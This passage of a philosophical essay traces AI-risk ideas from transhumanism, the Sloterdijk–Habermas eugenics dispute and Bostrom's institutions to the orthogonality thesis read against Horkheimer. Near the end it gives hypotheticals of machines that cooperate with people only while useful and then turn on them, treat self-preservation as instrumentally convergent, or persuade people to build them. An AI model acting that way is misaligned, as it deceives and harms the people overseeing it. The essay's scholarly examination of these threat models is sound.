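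At this time few transhumanists wanted to stop AI research. When the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 that people give up work on AI, nanotechnology and genetics, several critics answered that a ban was unrealistic, would deprive the world of great benefits, and might push the research underground or into less careful countries.

### Rules for the human park

The German quarrel began separately, with Peter Sloterdijk's lecture about books, "Rules for the Human Park." Sloterdijk, a philosopher in Karlsruhe who had written a bestseller on cynicism, first gave it in Basel in 1997, where it caused no scandal. He gave it again in July 1999 at a conference on philosophy after Heidegger at Elmau, a castle in Bavaria.

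The lecture, also available in Spanish as *Reglas para el Parque Humano* (1999), opens with the novelist Jean Paul's remark that books are thick letters to friends. Sloterdijk described humanism as an attempt to tame people by having them read the same books. He thought this was failing in an age of mass media, and he asked what would tame people next. He drew on Plato's picture of the statesman as a herdsman and Nietzsche's suspicion that priests and teachers had long been breeding people to be small and harmless. Near the end he raised the possibility of people one day selecting children's traits before birth. He thought that merely refusing this power would be futile, and that people needed a code of rules for using it.

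He did not say what the rules should be or who should write them. Andrew Fisher's *Flirting with fascism* points out that the lecture contains no detail about genetic research. But it did contain the words *Züchtung* (breeding) and *Selektion*, which a German audience could hardly hear as neutral. The Nazi regime forcibly sterilised about 400,000 people in twelve years, compared with some 64,000 under United States eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963. It also murdered between 200,000 and 300,000 disabled and mentally ill people. *Selektion* was also the word for the sorting of new arrivals at Auschwitz. The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, whose Jewish family had fled the Nazis, wrote that the word made him think of the platform there, and asked, "Is that only my problem?"

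In the weekly *Die Zeit* of 2 September 1999, Thomas Assheuer accused Sloterdijk of wanting an elite of philosophers and scientists to steer human evolution. A week later the paper printed Sloterdijk's reply, much of it an open letter to Habermas. Sloterdijk claimed Habermas had sent copies of the lecture to former students in the press, with instructions on how to misread it. He complained, "You have talked about me with numerous people, never with me," and declared critical theory dead as of 2 September.

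Fisher reports that Habermas appears to have written letters and made telephone calls against the lecture, but the story of the instructions rests on Sloterdijk's word. Sloterdijk also accused Habermas of a performative contradiction, a charge Habermas had once made against Horkheimer and Adorno. Habermas's theory says that norms are valid only if everyone affected can take part in discussing them, yet he had left Sloterdijk out of the discussion. Tugendhat asked in return whether critics now needed an author's consent. He was right that critics don't have to consult a lecturer first, but a campaign run through other people's articles would fit Habermas's theory badly.

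In Sloterdijk's defence, *Transgenous Philosophy* (2021) argues that his critics wilfully misread the lecture as a plan to engineer a superior human being, when its subject was what writing can still do after the age of the book. The Brazilian article *Sobre as regras para o parque humano* attributes the uproar less to fear of genetics than to a loosening of the strict rules by which Germans had interpreted their history since the war. Both arguments are plausible, but Sloterdijk could have expected that people in Germany would take a lecture combining breeding, selection and Nietzsche as a programme.

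### The child who cannot answer

Habermas gave his considered view two years later in a book translated into English as *The Future of Human Nature* (Habermas 2003). Without naming Sloterdijk in the text, he dismisses him as one of "a handful of freaked-out intellectuals". The phrases he quotes against Sloterdijk include one about a battle between large-scale and small-scale breeders of man, but he doesn't mention that Sloterdijk had presented that battle as Nietzsche's idea.

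His real target was liberal eugenics, in which the state forces nothing on anyone and parents buy the traits they want for their children. The topic was awkward for him, because he had long held that philosophers in a plural society should judge only questions of justice and leave people to decide for themselves how to live. As the review *Ruptured formalism* notes, bioethics forced him to give up this abstention. His reason was that genetic design might damage the conditions under which people can treat each other justly in the first place. The argument goes roughly as follows:

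1. People can take part in morality only if they see themselves as the authors of their own lives and see one another as equals.
2. To see herself as an author, a person must be able to trace her beginning to something no other person controlled, such as nature or God.
3. Parents shape a child by upbringing too, but they do so through words and reasons, which the child can later dispute and reject.
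4. A genetic programme gives her nothing to answer. If she rejects the intention behind it, she still carries that intention in her body.
5. She may therefore be unable to see herself as the undivided author of her life.
6. She can also never change places with her designer, whereas among equals no one's dependence on another may be irreversible.

If parents who want a violinist nag their daughter to practise, she can argue with them as a teenager and perhaps come to understand them as an adult. If they chose her genes for musical talent and she hates music, Habermas thinks she can do nothing comparable. He grants that a daughter who loves the violin would feel no such harm, and claims only that nobody can be sure in advance whether she will love it. Treatment for a terrible disease is different, because one can fairly assume that the child would have agreed to it.

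Habermas asked why people should not simply get used to having designed genes and say "so what?", and he admitted that he was far from having made his intuitions clear. The second step of his argument needs the most support. Nobody chooses their own genes, and it isn't obvious that a gene received by chance leaves a person freer than the same gene chosen by her mother.

Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a German philosopher sympathetic to transhumanism, attacks the contrast between the third and fourth steps. In *Beyond Humanism*, Sorgner (2010) gives the example of a deaf couple who chose a deaf sperm donor to have a deaf child. Such a child might later get an implant and hear. In 2007 surgeons in London used gene therapy on a 23-year-old man with an inherited form of blindness, and his sight improved modestly. But upbringing can be permanent, since hardly anyone can unlearn a mother tongue and some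 childhood damage never heals.

These examples show that genes are not always fixed and that education is not always open to revision. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that critics of this kind treat a claim about how persons understand themselves as an empirical claim about causes and effects. Habermas had written in a note that what counts is primarily the designer's intention, provided that the technology has proved to work. But the reply raises a problem. A designed child can argue with her parents about their intention, like any other child, though arguing cannot change the gene. If the intention matters more than the gene's effects, it is hard to see why she is less able to challenge her parents than a child they sent to the wrong school.

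Habermas presented his argument at a New York University colloquium led by the analytic philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Thomas Nagel. In his view, German philosophers were asking whether to allow the new techniques at all, while the Americans mostly took them for granted and asked how to distribute them fairly. He attributed this difference to an unbroken American trust in science and to a liberal tradition that fears the state much more than it fears what private people do to each other. German law at the time banned embryo screening and embryo research that other countries permitted.

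### Bostrom draws up the family tree

Bostrom's history of transhumanism gave the movement respectable ancestors. He traces the Enlightenment back to Francis Bacon's project of mastering nature to improve human life. Horkheimer and Adorno had also opened their critique of enlightenment with Bacon, but Bostrom doesn't discuss their book. He mentions reactions against "the rule of instrumental reason" in a single sentence, as a legacy of Romanticism found in some postmodernist writing, the New Age movement and parts of environmentalism.

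Further on he lists the sources of bioconservatism, including ancient taboos, the Greek idea of hubris, the Luddites, Marx, and continental philosophers' critiques of technology and of the rationalistic outlook that goes with it. The list is fair as a history of attitudes, since people who dislike genetic enhancement do draw on all of these. But he treats the continental critiques entirely as a source of opposition to enhancement, a subject on which Heidegger, Ellul and the early Frankfurt School said comparatively little. A reader who came to AI risk through this essay would have no reason to suspect that these thinkers had written about people losing control of their own methods.

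The essay presents Jonas as an influence on Leon Kass, the physician and ethicist who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics. Kass held that disgust at something like cloning can express a wisdom that reason cannot put into words. Bostrom remarks in a parenthesis that this "wisdom of repugnance" echoes Jonas's heuristics of fear. Kass acknowledged a debt to Jonas, but the two ideas differ. Kass trusts an immediate feeling that comes without argument, whereas Jonas wanted people to reach their fear through informed study. Jonas's approach is therefore closer to Bostrom's own catalogue of existential risks than to Kass's disgust.

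### What Bostrom answered

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replied directly to Jonas and Habermas the same year. It quotes Jonas's warning that genetic planning means "the future bondage of the living to the dead". Bostrom answers that later generations will have better technology than their ancestors, so they could make themselves less intelligent and shorter-lived if they preferred. He adds that if parents don't choose their children's genes, chance determines them, and that a real parent who treated children as nature does would be in jail for child abuse and murder.

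The first answer works for traits that later technology can undo, such as resistance to a disease, but less well for changes to what people want. If parents gave their children a cheerful, obedient temperament, the children would be able to reverse it but would not want to. Bostrom allows society to forbid genetic changes that would really harm a child, and he could include this one.

He quotes a sentence in which Habermas worries that knowing she was designed might restrict a person's choices, and might also undermine the symmetry between free and equal people. His reply deals almost entirely with the first worry. He argues that a person whose parents selected her genes has as much choice as one who got the same genes by luck, and has more if the selection made her healthier and more talented. He recalls that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted terrible psychological damage to children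 who learned they had been conceived in a test tube. He adds that if playing Mozart to pregnant women turned out to produce better violinists, nobody would ban it for fear that the children would feel programmed.

That is a strong answer on choice, but it doesn't address the symmetry worry. A slave with a generous master may have more options than a poor free man and still be right to object. Bostrom would have had to argue that designing a child gives parents no more standing over her than they already have, which may well be true, but he doesn't say it.

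Bostrom makes one exception to his general optimism, for someone who intends to create a being powerful enough to take over the planet. He thinks superintelligent machines might raise this problem within a few decades, and that anyone programming one should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than not launching it. In the history he goes further, saying that proceeding without safeguards could count as a crime against humanity, a phrase he takes from opponents of genetic engineering. When the whole species is at stake, Bostrom puts the burden of proof on the innovator, much as Jonas had, though he does not remark on the resemblance. He thanks Yudkowsky for comments on the paper about dignity.

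### Mill or Nietzsche

Bostrom also thought that transhumanism only superficially resembled the philosophy of Nietzsche, who had declared that man is something to overcome. Nietzsche had in mind the personal growth of exceptional individuals, whereas transhumanists care about liberty and everyone's welfare. In Bostrom's view, they therefore had at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill.

Sorgner disagreed in a 2009 article, arguing that Nietzsche's overhuman and the transhumanists' posthuman are fundamentally alike because both are a further stage of evolution that people bring about for themselves. Replies from his critics filled most of an issue of the movement's journal. Michael Hauskeller denied that Nietzsche meant evolution at all and pointed out that Nietzsche despised the wish for immortality. Bill Hibbard thought the overhuman was an ideal that could never exist, while posthumans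 might. Ilia Stambler objected that Nietzsche had little interest in technology.

Sorgner replied that Nietzsche called man a link between animal and overhuman, and that Nietzsche relied on education, which Sorgner considers the same kind of thing as genetic enhancement. His argument depends mostly on that equivalence, which can't be attributed to Nietzsche. But part of Sorgner's historical claim is plainly right, because More drew on Nietzsche when he founded extropianism. The movement had both influences, and Bostrom preferred the one his own branch resembled.

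Sorgner suspected that Bostrom's real motive was Nietzsche's reputation as a forerunner of the Nazis, which Sorgner considers undeserved. He also accused Habermas of smearing transhumanists by tying them to Nietzschean breeding fantasies. But the passage Sorgner objects to quotes Sloterdijk's lecture and cites the newspaper dossier about it. In it, Habermas calls the ideology "very German" and mentions none of the English-speaking transhumanists. The German quarrel and the transhumanist movement had developed in parallel and were easy to confuse.

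### Ancestry as an objection

Nearly twenty years later, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres used the history of transhumanism to criticize the movements that followed it. The acronym in the title of their paper, *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Singularitarians look forward to an intelligence explosion, cosmists look forward to spreading through space, and the rationalists here are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings.) Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and ideals descended from twentieth-century eugenics. They think the same ideals drive the race to build general-purpose AI, which in their view already harms people and cannot be properly tested because nobody has specified what it is for. They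 want engineers to build systems with a defined task.

Much of the history is sound. Huxley was a eugenicist, and Haldane attacked the racial and class prejudices of other eugenicists but still hoped to prevent the least capable one per cent from being born. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the extropian list in 1996. Philanthropists have also put more than $300 million into AI safety since 2015, which Bell and Taillandier link to Bostrom's work. Transhumanists answer that they have always condemned coercive state eugenics. This is true of the modern movement, but Habermas's objection was that eugenics can do harm without being coercive.

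Defenders of AI-risk research call the TESCREAL argument a genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The charge is fair when someone uses the history to dismiss the claim that a very capable machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, because that claim doesn't depend on wanting to live for ever or settle the galaxy. Norbert Wiener, who belonged to no such movement, gave much the same warning in 1960.

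Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest largely on expert judgement, which readers have to take on trust, so it matters more where that judgement came from. If many of the experts learned to think about the subject from the same few writers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. The movement's values also shaped its definitions. Anyone who uses Bostrom's term should know that he meant humanity's "potential" to include becoming posthuman, a belief that people who fear extinction need not share.

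Gebru and Torres's argument is harder to apply to the heirs who want AI development to stop. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares made the case in a book. This was roughly what Joy had proposed and transhumanists had dismissed in 2000. Gebru and Torres can reply that Yudkowsky would still like a posthuman future eventually, and that he helped to start the race he now wants to end. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general-purpose AI, in part by getting people interested in it. Altman's remark supports their account of how the race began, but it does not show whether he or Yudkowsky is right about where it leads.

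## 2005–2022: Institutions, style and mutual neglect

In 2005, the year he replied to Jonas and Habermas, Bostrom also got an institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. A small part of a gift from James Martin, a British author who had grown rich explaining computers to businesses, paid for it. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift until then. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* retells a story that Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors.

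Until the mid-2000s, people who worried about AI had met mostly on mailing lists. Over the next fifteen years they gained paid jobs, offices and forums with thousands of readers. Their separation from continental philosophy no longer depended on dislike, because ordinary decisions about whom to hire and what to read could keep the two apart.

### Questions "amenable to analysis"

The institute brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years, and its first major project was a study of human enhancement for the European Union. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff.

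Martin's school at Oxford supplied 60% of the institute's money until 2016, and a reinsurance company and private donors supplied the rest. After that its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook. The foundation gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

In April 2006 Bostrom reported that the institute would choose questions that were "amenable to analysis" and where new insights would do the most good. This was a sensible rule for four people on a three-year grant. It also excluded Heidegger's work without anyone having to read it, because a small team cannot analyse how a river comes to appear as a source of power and then brief a minister on the result.

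Oxford's philosophy faculty narrowed the field further with rules that made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, or anyone without a conventional academic career. Even so, the institute and the faculty, whose philosophers were mostly analytic, came to misunderstand each other badly. The faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg admits that the institute's members repeatedly misjudged how colleagues would take their messages, and he advises any successor to find "friendly local translators". The two groups misunderstood each other despite sharing so much training, so philosophical tradition can't be the only thing that kept readers of Bostrom and readers of Adorno apart.

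A second Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute, followed academic convention more closely. According to its *History of GPI*, it ran from 2018 to 2025 and covered philosophy, economics and psychology. Hilary Greaves was its first director. Open Philanthropy gave it about £2.4 million over five years, and the foundation's investigator for the grant was Nick Beckstead. Greaves and MacAskill later named him as one of two precedents for their case for longtermism. Such overlaps are common in a young field, but they show how few people were deciding what its researchers should read.

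### Votes instead of referees

In November 2006 the Future of Humanity Institute started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky became a main contributor. He founded LessWrong in 2009. *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* (Reason, 2021) traces LessWrong's first readers to Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and transhumanist mailing lists. The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill helped found.

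On both forums, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes of users with high scores count for more. Posts with many points stay in view longer. A teenager without a degree can therefore outrank a professor, which would be unlikely in a journal. But voting also rewards writing that regular readers can judge quickly by standards they already share, and continental writers often try to challenge those standards.

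Moderators can correct for this by featuring posts themselves. In 2020 they featured an interview with Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher of science at the University of Illinois. One moderator explained that its perspective felt "somewhat alien" and might therefore hold insights he would otherwise miss. But Livengood was not a continental critic. He had read LessWrong as a graduate student and thought its discussions were like those of good amateurs or beginning professionals in his own field.

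### Quine as next of kin

The community's best-known attempt to find its place in philosophy was *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011) by Luke Muehlhauser, who became head of the Singularity Institute later that year. He told readers that most of their positions were already known as Quinean naturalism. W. V. Quine, a Harvard logician who had learned much from Carnap, held that philosophy is continuous with science and that the study of knowledge belongs to psychology. Muehlhauser noted with approval that both Quine and Yudkowsky preferred to dissolve the traditional big questions rather than answer them.

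The post's one remark on recent continental thought is that Quine "regarded postmodernism as sophistry". Quine had acted on that opinion in 1992, when he signed a letter urging Cambridge not to give Jacques Derrida, the French post-structuralist, an honorary degree. LessWrong's readers thus learned of Quine's low opinion of continental philosophy from the same post that introduced him as their intellectual ancestor.

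They got little encouragement to read Quine either. Muehlhauser added that most people would do better to study statistics, AI and cognitive science. Yudkowsky denied that his views descended from Quine's. He said he had invented his positions as his theory of friendly AI required them, then searched online for the nearest philosophical equivalent. He thought some wheels are "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify". He judged a post by how far it helped to build a friendly AI, drew people into the human project or permanently cleared up a confusion. Readers who considered Quine optional would hardly feel obliged to read Heidegger.

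One commenter traced the site's philosophy to an even earlier ancestor, calling it "logical empiricism with a computational twist". Muehlhauser partly agreed, and described much AI research as an update of Carnap's early work. Livengood placed LessWrong in a science-minded camp, and thought Carnap would belong to it too if he were alive. He also included a university in Munich, so where people worked no longer reliably indicated what they read. His interviewer mentioned the French philosophers from Sartre to Foucault only as an example of academic celebrity, which Livengood said he wasn't qualified to explain.

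Critics also complained that the community had "badly reinvented" analytic philosophy. In 2020 Reason offered bounties to anyone who could find clear precedents in mainstream philosophy for ideas that Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander had presented as their own. A few readers turned to continental philosophers. One found many of the observations on Overcoming Bias about status and self-deception in Nietzsche, mixed with "a whole lot of nonsense". Another, who had studied both traditions for twelve years before turning to AI safety, admired Merleau-Ponty but accused Derrida and Foucault of undermining rational inquiry.

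### Existential risk as ideology

Critical theorists, for their part, habitually asked whose interests a set of ideas served, which made close reading seem unnecessary. An ideology, in their sense, is a body of belief that owes its success to the social arrangements it protects. A critic who has identified one may feel little need to check whether its arguments are correct.

Alice Crary teaches at the New School in New York, where Jonas once taught, and has also held a fellowship at Oxford. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary 2021) deals with charity, above all for animals, and never discusses existential risk, though readers sometimes treat it as a critique of that subject. Evaluators can count the results of a campaign for larger cages within a year, so it wins funding over a vegan group that works through churches and street markets in a Black neighbourhood, whose results can't be counted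 that way. Crary argues that better measurement would not fix this, because values such as justice are visible only to someone with a trained sensitivity to a situation and its history, and effective altruists try to judge from no standpoint at all.

Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer had replied to similar critics that effective altruists can also consult history and social theory. Crary thinks this still treats a movement for justice as a means of producing effects. She may be right that people need moral sensitivity to recognise an injustice. But someone who recognises it can still ask which of two campaigns is more likely to end it, and estimates of effects help answer that question.

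Two years later, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) attacked the concern with existential risk. She argues that longtermists owe their success to being compatible with the economic system that made their donors rich, and that they encourage those donors to see themselves as saviours. This may well explain why longtermists received funding, but it does not show that the donors are wrong about AI. A grain merchant's fortune had also paid for Horkheimer's institute. Crary separately argues that the longtermists' calculations are empty, because she thinks there is no abstract question of whether extra happy people make the world better.

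Crary says almost nothing about the AI argument itself. She describes the feared machine as "AI unaligned with liberal values", which makes it sound like a political opponent. Bostrom feared a machine that would kill liberals and their opponents alike while pursuing a goal unrelated to either. Crary later extended her charge in a talk in the Netherlands, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026).

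Art schools also published such criticism. *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay published by the University of Arts and Design in Karlsruhe, sets photographs of Mars and a Rubens painting of Phaeton's fall beside a long discussion of Bostrom. It contains a good objection to his idea of humanity's potential. If enhancement has no final stage, as transhumanists say, it is unclear when people would stop being a means to that potential and start enjoying it.

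The essay is less careful with numbers. It gives Greaves and MacAskill's assumed chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.001% instead of 0.1%. The hundredfold error hardly affects the moral objection, but a reader on the other side could take it as a reason to stop reading.

Outside the universities, AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning group in Berlin and Zurich, published a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which argues more from rights than from ideology. They object that the chance of an AI catastrophe, unlike the odds of a coin toss, is an opinion collected from experts, and that multiplying it by trillions of future lives makes a guess look like a measurement. They also think the method is biased towards dangers with short causal chains. For example, rights violations could weaken democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against any catastrophe,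 but that sequence is hard to put in a formula. They worry that technical questions displace democratic ones, much as Habermas did in 1968.

Their charge of technological determinism is weaker. It fits executives who announce that general AI is on its way. But they also cite Yudkowsky's demand to shut down AI development as a pessimistic example of it, and nobody would demand to shut down something he thought inevitable.

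### Three reference lists

Citations are firmer evidence of neglect than impressions are. Muehlhauser's post cites no continental philosophers. Its seven references are to six works of psychology and a talk by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Two of the 41 notes in Crary's 2021 article cite the Frankfurt School (Adorno and his successor Axel Honneth), but her main authorities are English-speaking moral philosophers such as Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and Bernard Williams. The 39 notes in her 2023 article cite three papers by Bostrom, but not *Superintelligence* or any technical work on AI. They also don't cite Horkheimer, Heidegger, Ellul or Jonas.

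Three short lists can't represent the bibliographies of the main books on either side, and authors read more than they cite. Still, it is unexpected that a critic attacking the idea of existential risk in *Radical Philosophy*, a journal with Marxist roots, made no use of the continental philosophers who had written about technology escaping control. The Karlsruhe essay also takes several of its objections from English-language philosophy, including Williams and John Rawls. Much of the left's criticism of longtermists therefore came from within the longtermists' own philosophical tradition.

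Missing translations explain some of the neglect. Günther Anders, another student of Heidegger's, published a book in 1956 about people who feel obsolete beside their own machines, but it had no complete English edition during this period. Gilbert Simondon's 1958 French study of technical objects appeared in English only in 2017. But the main texts of Horkheimer, Adorno, Heidegger and Ellul had been available in English for decades when LessWrong opened. In the other direction, Suhrkamp, the publisher of Adorno and Habermas, released *Superintelligence* in German within months of the original.

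Some people did move between the two fields. Thomas Moynihan, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *X-Risk* (2020), a history of the idea of human extinction in which Kant is central. His publisher, Urbanomic, is better known for continental philosophy and art theory.

### "I kinda skimmed"

In 2022, both forums had a chance to answer an unfamiliar kind of critic, the essayist Venkatesh Rao. He accepted that AI could cause ordinary engineering disasters, as bridges and nuclear weapons can, but rejected any special fear of it. He argued that people take traits they think they see in themselves, such as sentience or general intelligence, imagine a "super" version, and project it onto a machine, which he called hyperanthropomorphism. He thought the words for such traits were so poorly defined that fears expressed in them were readable but meaningless, like the sentence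 "water is triangular".

Rao took the idea of philosophical nonsense from the Oxford philosopher Ryle, and Carnap had made almost the same charge against Heidegger. Rao therefore ran into a barrier of style more than of tradition. He admitted that he often stated his position, not always politely, and then walked away.

The most popular comment on LessWrong included an apology for having "kinda skimmed" the essay. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader complained that people there had merely asserted that Rao was wrong. Another replied, "Engagement does not require conceding that the other person is right", and then gave a substantive argument.

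Suppose a computer simulates every possible design for an industrial robot and picks the one whose effects on the world come closest to some target. The winning design will be extremely good at hitting the target, and also at persuading people to build it. The search doesn't need to be conscious. Evolution has no mind either, and it still produces viruses that disrupt whole societies. No real computer could check every design, so intelligence matters because it finds good designs after checking fewer, and this efficiency can be measured.

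This answers Rao's charge that the fear depends on a muddle about minds. The commenter replaced a vague word with a precise one, as an analytic philosopher would repair a premise. He also said that "a lot of philosophy" that seemed beside the point obscured the valid part of the essay. That philosophy included Rao's question of why people imagine a dangerous machine as an enlarged version of themselves, which the commenter did not address. Rao shares the blame, since comparing people's fears to a fear of ghosts gives them little reason to read carefully.

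### Lucid or important

The general quarrel returned in 2025, when "How Continental Philosophers 'Argue'", by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, said that they argue very badly. *A "Defense" of Continental Philosophy*, a friend's half-ironic reply, described most of the response as jokes and insults. The friend suggested three differences in taste. The first two were that analytic philosophers prefer simple theories and questions they can settle, while continental philosophers prefer complexity and questions that matter. He sided with the analytic philosophers on simplicity and with the continental philosophers on which questions to ask. The third was that continental philosophy may be closer to art than to argument, though he could not decide whether it succeeded as art.

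The reply includes a story about Derek Parfit as a young man. Parfit heard a continental philosopher speak on something important, perhaps suicide or the meaning of life, and could not understand him. He then heard an analytic philosopher speak clearly about something trivial. Parfit asked himself whether continental philosophers were more likely to become clear or analytic philosophers to become less trivial, and he chose analytic philosophy. His later work on extinction suggests that he chose well, at least for himself.

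Horkheimer, Ellul and Dreyfus all made claims that a critic could test or reject, so the complaint that continental writers make no testable claims fits Heidegger's account of enframing much better than it fits them. Treating continental philosophy as art therefore concedes too much to that complaint.

Analytic philosophers can also have trouble settling their disagreements. Livengood said he found it "very unsettling" that he had no good sense of what would resolve a philosophical disagreement. No experiment could show that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% rather than 1%, although a great deal of money depends on the difference.

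Continental writers complain in return that analytic writers take problems as given. Greaves and MacAskill asked what $100 would buy, which is the right question for a donor, but a reader who starts there may never ask who allowed a few companies to take the risk. Müller and Spielkamp make this point when they say that people now discuss how to align a superintelligence instead of which AI systems they want. Weizenbaum made the same point about data banks in 1972.

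The complaint is most useful when the critic shows which conclusion it would change. Crary does this once, when she notes that Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), ranks environmental damage below AI partly because it would be more likely to cause extinction indirectly, through political collapse. She asks why an indirect route should make it less urgent. The two could have debated this question, and either could have turned out to be wrong. Ord has a partial answer, since he counts such causes as "risk factors" and thinks some matter more than many direct risks.

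## From 2012: The orthogonality thesis and the critique of instrumental reason

Critical theorists who attacked the idea of existential risk mostly did not address the argument for thinking a very capable machine could be dangerous. Bostrom (2012) set out that argument in *The Superintelligent Will*, and one of its two main premises closely resembles what Horkheimer said about modern reason in the 1940s.

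That premise is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". "More or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thought that such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

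Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A machine with this skill could work out how to buy a steelworks to make paperclips, but the skill alone would never lead it to conclude that the world had enough of them.

The background to the thesis is David Hume's view that a belief, even about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and keep making paperclips. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire might override any motives that beliefs supply, high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it, and some machines might have nothing like beliefs or desires at all. He also borrows Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays,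 and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational, but Bostrom needs to show only that the man could still plan extremely well.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A note also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, which is not the same as what anyone knows how to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower thesis, closer to engineering. He argued that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could physically exist, that people able to build a human-level AI could give it any goal, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build.

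### Decimals of pi and human rights

In *End of Reason*, Horkheimer had summed up the features of modern reason as "the optimum adaptation of means to ends", and he considered this kind of reason as indispensable in war as in business. Bostrom could have defined intelligence the same way.

Horkheimer's account of instrumental reason starts from the premise that reason only calculates and infers. Bostrom assumes less, since he stipulates what he means by "intelligence" and leaves open whether full rationality requires more. He allows that Parfit's man may lack a sensitivity to "objective reason", which was Horkheimer's term for what modern people had lost.

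Horkheimer and Bostrom agree most closely that good behaviour adopted for its usefulness lasts only while it is useful. Horkheimer's example was support for human rights that ends once a dictatorship becomes more useful. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as it can. It cooperates with people while that helps it calculate more decimals, and turns on them as soon as it predicts it can calculate more without them.

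Horkheimer and Bostrom differ about what end means ultimately serve. Horkheimer thought it was self-preservation. For Bostrom, self-preservation is itself a means that most goals require (he calls this instrumental convergence), and the final goal can be anything, including making paperclips. Both could be right, since Horkheimer was describing human beings, who evolved to survive.

Bostrom and Horkheimer also make different kinds of claim. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds could exist, so its truth doesn't depend on anyone building one. Horkheimer was diagnosing a society that had once reasoned differently. A historian could damage his account by showing that medieval merchants thought no harder about ends than modern ones do, but this wouldn't affect Bostrom's thesis. Refuting that would require showing that certain goals cannot survive in a sufficiently intelligent mind.

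### What Horkheimer could accept

Horkheimer can accept the orthogonality thesis. The older philosophers he admired counted calculation as one part of reason, and a machine with only that part is conceivable.

In the *Republic*, Plato, one of Horkheimer's models, tries to prove that whoever lives by objective reason also lives happily. This suggests that a mind that saw the good would want it, which seems to count against the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom answers that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan perfectly and lack the faculty for grasping them. Horkheimer might have welcomed that answer. Shea argues in *Postmetaphysical Conundrums* that Horkheimer's critique makes a problematic return to metaphysics, although Horkheimer had set out to find an alternative to it. If Horkheimer accepted the thesis, he could criticise the people who build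 such a machine without claiming that the machine has overlooked a truth about the cosmos.

Horkheimer would have objected to anyone who took the orthogonality thesis as a description of reason itself. In a footnote to *Eclipse of Reason*, he discusses Max Weber, whose school distinguished "functional" from "substantial" rationality. He criticizes Weber for not believing that people could use even substantial rationality to distinguish one end from another, and he calls Weber's pessimism a stepping-stone in philosophy's retreat from defining man's goal. He would probably have thought that a research field that defines intelligence as skill at means-ends reasoning took that retreat further.

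The orthogonality thesis fits Horkheimer's views well as a description of what engineers have built, but his explanation for it would depend on the decade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the 1930s he blamed suffering on a lack of rational social organisation, and by the 1940s he had come to blame rationality. The earlier Horkheimer would have asked who ordered the paperclip machine and how they expected to profit from it.

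Walsh (2024), in *Alienation and Autonomy*, a dissertation at Emory University, thinks the later view was a mistake. He argues that Horkheimer, Adorno and Habermas misunderstood the logic of capitalism because they adopted the critique of instrumental reason. He also blames that critique for their Eurocentrism and for critical theory's drift into moral theory with no account of society to support it. The directors of a paperclip company, for example, may think deeply about what is worth making and still have to show a profit to stay in business. If so, more reflection about ends would not change what companies build, and the remedy would have to be economic. Walsh's argument, if correct, would undermine Horkheimer's explanation of why people would build such machines, a question the orthogonality thesis does not address.

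### The soldier and the general

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven, made the best-known direct attack on the use of the thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument for AI risk like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
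3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

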